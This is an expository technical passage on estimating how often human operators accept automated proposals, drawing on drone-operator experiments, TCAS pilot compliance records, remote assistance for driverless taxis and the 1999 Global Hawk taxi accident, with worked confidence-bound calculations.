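In the drone mission, the checkpoints determine when the operator can make decisions. In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012), operators could influence that timing. Participants supervised simulated air, sea and land vehicles that searched for and tracked targets. An automated planner kept producing new schedules, and the system occasionally prompted the operator to compare the latest one with the current plan. Meanwhile, the vehicles kept following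 the last approved plan.

The 29 participants each completed three 15-minute sessions. Prompts initially came every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, and each participant started one session at each setting. They could then use a dial to choose any interval from 1 to 360 seconds or turn the prompts off. The averages below exclude the 10 sessions in which a participant turned the prompts off at any point.

| Initial interval | Participants who never changed it | Median of the average interval in use | Mean | Standard deviation |
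|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 12 of 29 | 30 s | 65 s | 68 s |
| 45 s | 13 of 29 | 45 s | 70 s | 56 s |
| 120 s | 8 of 29 | 93 s | 102 s | 58 s |

Participants used the dial in 54 of the 87 sessions, so most had views about how often they wanted a prompt. But their choices stayed near the experimenters' initial setting, which Clare and colleagues call a framing effect. Differences between groups can't explain this, because the same people took part under all three settings. Choices also varied widely from person to person. With an initial interval of 30 seconds, the standard deviation was slightly larger than the mean.

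The default mattered for results as well as for preferences, because system performance was significantly lower when prompts started out more frequent.

These choices concern when to consider a plan, not whether to accept it, so they don't provide a value for p_del. But they cast doubt on whether a delegation rate is a fixed trait of the operator. An interface that preselects "let the drone choose" will probably record more delegations than one that opens with a list of roads. If so, a rate measured in training should apply only to missions with the same interface, even if Feng and colleagues are right that the map makes no difference.

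Before adding the dial, the same laboratory had run an experiment that prompted participants at fixed intervals. Participants could accept the planner's schedule, reject it or try to modify it. Clare and colleagues report that at least a third of them ignored the prompts. In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) found that participants who ignored the prompts had higher workloads and performed worse, and that people with video game experience cooperated more with the automation.

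The association doesn't show which came first, since people may ignore prompts because they are already overloaded. The size of the minority matters more for a planner, because if a third of operators rarely engage with a machine's proposals, an average over all operators describes neither group.

### A lower bound from 100 requests

Suppose a log shows that an operator delegated 60 times in 100 requests. The earlier estimate for this case subtracted two standard errors and used 0.5. An exact calculation looks for the smallest delegation probability p at which 60 or more delegations would still happen at least 5% of the time:

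Σ C(100, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.05, summed over k from 60 to 100,

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k requests out of 100. The solution is p ≈ 0.513. With 95% confidence, the operator delegates at least 51.3% of the time, and the worst-case flight time is 180 + 120/0.513 ≈ 414 units. For 99% confidence, the bound falls to about 0.48 and the time rises to 430.

A log from real missions may not stop at exactly 100 requests. If the operator never volunteers a helpful road, each mission to w2 and w6 ends with its first delegation, so 60 delegations mean 60 missions, however many requests those take. The equation for the lower bound stays the same, because the 60th delegation comes within 100 requests exactly when the first 100 requests include at least 60 delegations.

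The calculation assumes that every request has the same chance of delegation and that outcomes are independent. Sixty missions with 100 requests contain 60 first requests and 40 that follow a refusal, and designers can analyse the second group separately. If the operator delegated in 24 of those 40, the lower bound on the chance of delegation after a refusal is about 0.46, which gives 441 units. A much lower rate in this group would show that refusals tend to follow one another, and the overall delegation rate would be too high to use for the guarantee.

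Pooling several operators weakens the bound considerably. Suppose half of all operators delegate 90% of the time and half delegate 30%, for an average of 60%, and the 100 requests come from ten operators chosen at random, with ten requests each. The variance of the observed rate has one part from differences between operators and one from chance within each operator's requests:

(0.09 + 0.15/10)/10 = 0.0105.

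Here 0.09 is the variance of the operators' rates, and 0.15 is the average of p(1 − p) for the two types. The standard error is therefore about 0.10, compared with 0.05 for 100 independent requests with a single rate. The log gives only as much precision as about 23 independent requests, and the 95% lower bound on the pool's average drops to about 0.43.

Even the true average of 0.6 would not be safe to use. It gives a worst-case time of 380 units, but the times for the two types are 313 and 580, with a mean of 447.

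If the planner knows who is on duty, it can use that person's own record, but ten requests are too few to estimate the delegation rate precisely. For an operator who delegated in 3 of 10 requests, the exact 95% lower bound on that rate is only 0.087, which gives a worst-case time of about 1,550 units, compared with 580 at the observed rate. Most of that difference comes from the small number of recorded requests, and more training flights with this operator would reduce it.

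A larger sample does not correct for requests that differ from those on the coming mission. The 100 requests have to resemble the mission's in the interface, the operator's workload, the time into the shift, the drone's recent record and how the proposed roads look to the operator. The last condition is the hardest to check. To test whether the rate carries over, researchers could have the same operators fly two different maps and record the road the drone would have chosen at each request. With 100 independent requests per map and rates near 60%, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so an operator whose rate drops by 10 points could easily look unchanged.

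## Records of systems in service: modelled and actual human responses

Airliners provide the large samples that experiments with drone operators lack. All large passenger and cargo aircraft must carry the *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, or TCAS. If another aircraft comes too close, TCAS issues a *resolution advisory*, such as an instruction to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. The pilot decides whether to comply, much as an operator accepts or rejects the road that a drone proposes. Radar records show how much the compliance rate depends on the situation.

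### Pilots with fixed response probabilities

In the TCAS pilot model, the pilot starts the manoeuvre five seconds after the advisory and accelerates at a quarter of g, but real pilots are less regular. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) lists variable pilot behaviour among the reasons a robust system is hard to build. ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, therefore computes advisories from a probabilistic model that can include the pilot.

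In 2011, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, modelled collision avoidance as a Markov decision process in which the system picks advisories and chance determines the pilot's response. After a first advisory, the pilot starts to respond with probability 1/6 in each second. They chose this value to make the average delay five seconds. The penalty is 1 for a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and 0.01 for a first advisory, to discourage needless alerts.

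A game with an unrestricted pilot would not work here, for the same reason as with Fu and Topcu's robot arm. The worst pilot ignores every advisory, so the planner would never issue any.

The system may later reverse an advisory or strengthen it to 2,500 feet per minute. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer tried two models of the pilot's response. In both, the pilot starts following the new advisory with probability 1/4 per second. Until then, the pilot follows no advisory in the first model and keeps following the old one in the second.

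This difference changes the computed advice. Suppose both aircraft were flying level and the pilot has begun to follow an instruction to descend. With the second model, the planner reverses the advisory in a wider range of positions, because a pilot who continues to descend needs more time to reverse the manoeuvre. It also strengthens the descent in some positions, which it never does with the first model because any change in that model is likely to make the pilot stop responding.

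The system can't directly observe whether the pilot is responding, so it uses Bayes' rule to estimate this from the aircraft's vertical speed, much as Costen and colleagues' planner estimates whether an operator is tired. In one simulated encounter, the estimated probability that the pilot was responding reached 95% ten seconds after the pilot began to respond to a strengthened advisory.

Nineteen seconds into that encounter, the three options had similar expected costs of 0.044 for "descend", 0.046 for no advisory and 0.055 for "climb". The system chose "descend", and the aircraft were 441 feet apart vertically when they passed. TCAS issued the same advisory six seconds later, too late to prevent a near mid-air collision.

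Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer then tested each set of advisories on half a million simulated encounters, with pilots who matched the assumed model and pilots who didn't. Each entry is the number of near mid-air collisions per 100,000 encounters.

| Advisories computed for | Pilot always responds the same way | Pilot may drop a changed advisory | Pilot may keep to the old advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
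| A pilot who always responds the same way | 5.8 | 14.0 | 9.3 |
| A pilot who may drop a changed advisory | 5.9 | 7.2 | 6.5 |
| A pilot who may keep to the old advisory | 7.3 | 7.9 | 6.7 |
| TCAS | 11.3 | 26.9 | 20.6 |

The standard errors average about 10% of the estimates, so some of the small differences may be noise, but the main effect is much larger. Advisories computed for a perfectly regular pilot lead to more than twice as many near collisions if the pilot may drop a changed advisory. Advisories that allow for this behaviour perform almost as well with a regular pilot as those computed for one. The computed systems issued advisories in 12% to 13% of encounters, compared with 48% for TCAS.

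These simulations show that an approximate model of the pilot can be useful even when it is wrong. But the simulated pilots are all fairly obedient. If an advisory stays in force for 15 seconds, the chance that a pilot in the probabilistic models still hasn't started to respond is (5/6)¹⁵, or about 6%. *Robustness of optimized collision avoidance logic to modeling errors* (2010) had already raised the concern that such models may not represent the real world adequately.

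### How often pilots comply

In *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories* (2018), Londner and Moss analysed 80,955 encounters that US radars recorded between 2008 and 2016. In each, the first advisory was to climb or descend. They counted a pilot as complying if the aircraft reached at least 400 feet per minute in the advised direction within 15 seconds. By this lenient standard, 44% of pilots did not comply, and the rate varied widely between situations.

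| Situation | Pilots who complied |
|---|---|
| All encounters | 56% |
| Advisory to descend | 77% |
| Advisory to climb | 44% |
| Approach to parallel runways | 45% |
| Advisory against the aircraft's current climb or descent | 29% |
| Both of the last two | 7% |

The lowest and highest compliance rates come from aircraft approaching parallel runways with another aircraft less than a nautical mile away. When a pilot is descending at 500 to 1,000 feet per minute, the compliance rate is 4.4% for an advisory to climb and 99.98% for an advisory to descend.

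The second figure is weak evidence of obedience, because an aircraft that continues its descent already meets the 400-foot standard. Like the laboratory count of participants who confirmed a program's recommendation, it includes both people who followed the machine and people who would have done the same thing without it.

The low figure doesn't necessarily indicate carelessness either, because pilots often reject advisories based on information the system lacks. Pilots on parallel approaches often have the other aircraft in sight, and a climb would mean abandoning the landing. US rules let pilots disregard an advisory if they have definitely seen the aircraft that triggered it and can stay clear of it, or if they believe complying would be unsafe. Londner and Moss also cite an analysis in which 51% of advisories occurred while the aircraft had the standard 500 feet of vertical separation.

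Like the laboratory results, these records are evidence against Feng and colleagues' expectation that a delegation probability carries over from one mission to another. If drone operators varied as much as pilots do, the worst-case flight time for the mission to w1, w2 and w6 would be 394 units at an average rate of 56%, but about 2,900 at a checkpoint where the rate was 4.4%. The size of the variation may differ between pilots under time pressure and drone operators choosing roads.

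### Why an average rate understates the risk

Londner and Moss tested what happens when a simulation ignores how pilot compliance varies between types of encounter. They simulated almost four million encounters with two models of the pilot. One gave every pilot a 66% chance of complying with a TCAS advisory. The other used a separate rate for each type of encounter, also averaging 66%. The chance of a near mid-air collision was 21% higher in the second model when both aircraft had TCAS, and 11% higher when only one did.

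The averages match, but in the second model, pilots tend to comply less often in the encounters where compliance would help most. For example, suppose there are two equally common types of encounter. In one, following the advisory lowers the chance of a near collision by 0.1, and 90% of pilots follow it. In the other, it lowers the chance by 0.5, and 42% follow it. The average compliance rate is 66%, which suggests an average reduction of 0.66 × 0.3 = 0.198. The actual reduction is

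(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.42 × 0.5)/2 = 0.15.

The size of this effect in real traffic is uncertain. In the simulated encounters where compliance helped most, the aircraft typically flew straight at each other. The simulation's compliance rates came from recorded encounters, which included aircraft on parallel paths whose pilots could probably see each other. Londner and Moss acknowledge this mismatch. Pilots might comply more often in a real emergency than the simulation assumes.

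Differences in compliance rates can also change which advisory is best. Away from parallel approaches, 58% of pilots followed an advisory to climb and 69% followed one to descend. If the remaining pilots do nothing, "descend" is the better advisory whenever its benefit, if followed, is more than 84% of the benefit of "climb". A planner that assumes equal compliance would choose "climb" when that figure is between 84% and 100%.

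### How the definition changes the rate

European records show how much a compliance rate depends on the counting method. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, examined 1,176 first advisories from 12 months of radar data. One of their methods compares the aircraft's vertical speed with fixed thresholds. The other allows five seconds for the pilot to react and then accounts for how fast an aircraft can change its vertical speed. It also identifies weak responses, where the aircraft moves in the right direction but too slowly.

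| Method | After 8 seconds | After 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed thresholds | 37.9% | 55.1% |
| Allowing for reaction time | 55.0% | 53.7% |
| Allowing for reaction time, weak responses included | 86.4% | 82.1% |

The same pilots therefore have a compliance rate between 38% and 86%. Used as delegation probabilities in the drone mission, 38% and 86% would give worst-case flight times of 497 and 319 units, respectively. Delegation is easier to count than compliance because an operator cannot partly choose a road.

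For advisories to climb or descend, compliance never exceeded 33% under either method. Michalski and Drozdowski required a vertical speed much closer to the 1,500 feet per minute that the advisory requests, so this result doesn't show that European pilots comply less often than American ones.

Pilots' own accounts suggest far fewer refusals. In the *TCAS RA Survey*, which covered the five years to 2017, about 15% of the pilots who had received an advisory reported an event in which the crew did not follow one as instructed, or at all. Pilots may forget such events or be reluctant to report them. They may also count a slow climb as compliance when a radar analyst would not. Designers who ask operators how often they delegate could face the same problem.

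### Driverless taxis and requests per mile

In a driverless taxi service, the vehicle can request help from remote staff when its software can't resolve a situation, such as a blocked lane. The number of requests per mile or per vehicle measures how often vehicles request help but not how staff respond, so it isn't a delegation probability.

Two invented fleets show the difference.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
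|---|---|---|
| Requests per 1,000 miles | 10 | 1 |
| Requests in which staff accept the vehicle's own proposal | 95% | 50% |
| Times staff overrule the vehicle per 1,000 miles | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Fleet A's vehicles send requests ten times as often, but its staff are much more likely to accept what the vehicle proposes. A planner who used the request rate to measure human interference would therefore get the comparison wrong. The rate per vehicle also rises when each vehicle drives more miles.

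Better software can lower both the number of requests and the acceptance rate, even when staff behave exactly as before. Suppose a fleet sends 100 requests, 90 easy and 10 hard. Staff accept the vehicle's proposal in all the easy cases and 3 of the hard ones, so the acceptance rate is 93%. If an update then lets the vehicles handle the easy cases on their own, requests fall by 90% and the acceptance rate drops to 30%.

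The vehicle's authority to decline advice also matters. If staff accept the vehicle's proposal with probability d, and the vehicle declines contrary advice with probability c, its own choice prevails with probability d + (1 − d)c, which is 0.6 for d = 0.5 and c = 0.2. If the vehicle may always decline, the planner can guarantee a result at least as good as it could without the staff, provided that waiting for an answer does not worsen the result. The staff are then a source of information rather than a second player. Any of these arrangements could produce the same request rate.

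### The Global Hawk accident

A machine can also fail to do what its operator asked. In December 1999, a Global Hawk, a large unmanned reconnaissance aircraft, landed at Edwards Air Force Base in California and stopped. It then accelerated, veered off the runway and damaged its nose gear and sensors. According to Feng and colleagues, the operator had commanded a taxi speed of 6 knots, but the aircraft reached 155 knots (287 km/h) under the control of its mission planning software. They cite *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents* (Williams, 2006), which treats the automation of flight control as one of three types of control problem in unmanned aircraft.

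News reports of the Air Force investigation describe the cause differently. Liang (2000), in *Air Force*, reports that the investigators blamed a software glitch. Aviation Week's *High taxi speed caused Global Hawk accident, board says* reports that the aircraft was "mistakenly commanded" to taxi at 155 knots. These accounts are compatible if the wrong speed came from the stored mission plan and took precedence over the operator's command.

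The drone game cannot represent an event like this. When the operator picks a road, the drone always flies it, and every leg takes 60 time units. The model has no outcome in which software alters a command, and no variable for speed. Its guarantee covers every operator strategy, but the Global Hawk's operator did nothing unusual, and the behaviour missing from the model was the machine's.

A single accident shows that such an event is possible, so a model that rules it out is incomplete. Estimating how often the event happens also requires the number of runs. One failure in 100 taxi runs would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with any failure rate up to about 4.7%. For one failure in 10,000 runs, the limit would be about 0.05%.

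Later Global Hawk accidents show how the operator's list of options can differ from a modeller's. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's report on a 2018 crash off Spain, planners enter the aircraft's waypoints weeks before a flight. The aircraft follows some of them automatically, and the pilot can select others by hand, such as a place to divert to. A place that nobody entered isn't on the pilot's list, even if it would be a sensible choice in an emergency.

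Air Combat Command described another accident in which the pilot overrode the aircraft's altitude instead of sending it a new route. The override left the aircraft about 4,000 feet too high on its final approach. A model in which operators choose only routes would not have included this possibility.

### What operational logs leave out

The US radar data don't include conversations with air traffic control or show whether a pilot had seen the other aircraft. Londner and Moss expect both to affect compliance. Michalski and Drozdowski measured how often European pilots failed to comply but did not study why.

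The logs also omit people who never received a proposal. In 14 days of European airline traffic, Michalski and Drozdowski found 696 flights, or 0.6%, that spent at least five minutes at or above about 10,000 feet with resolution advisories switched off. They believe most of these crews had selected the wrong mode. On another 1.4% of flights, TCAS wasn't working at all. None of these flights could count as a refusal, because the crews received no advisory. A log of a drone operator's decisions would have the same gap if the operator could turn off the drone's requests.

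Even a complete list of decisions can mislead if it doesn't record the alternatives. Suppose an operator picked r7 on 10 of 40 visits to w2. If r7 was available every time, the operator chose it 25% of the time. If bad weather had closed it on the other 30 visits, the operator chose it whenever possible. The fairness assumption also depends on this information, because it applies only to options the operator keeps being offered. To tell these cases apart, the drone's software would have to save the list of available roads at each request.
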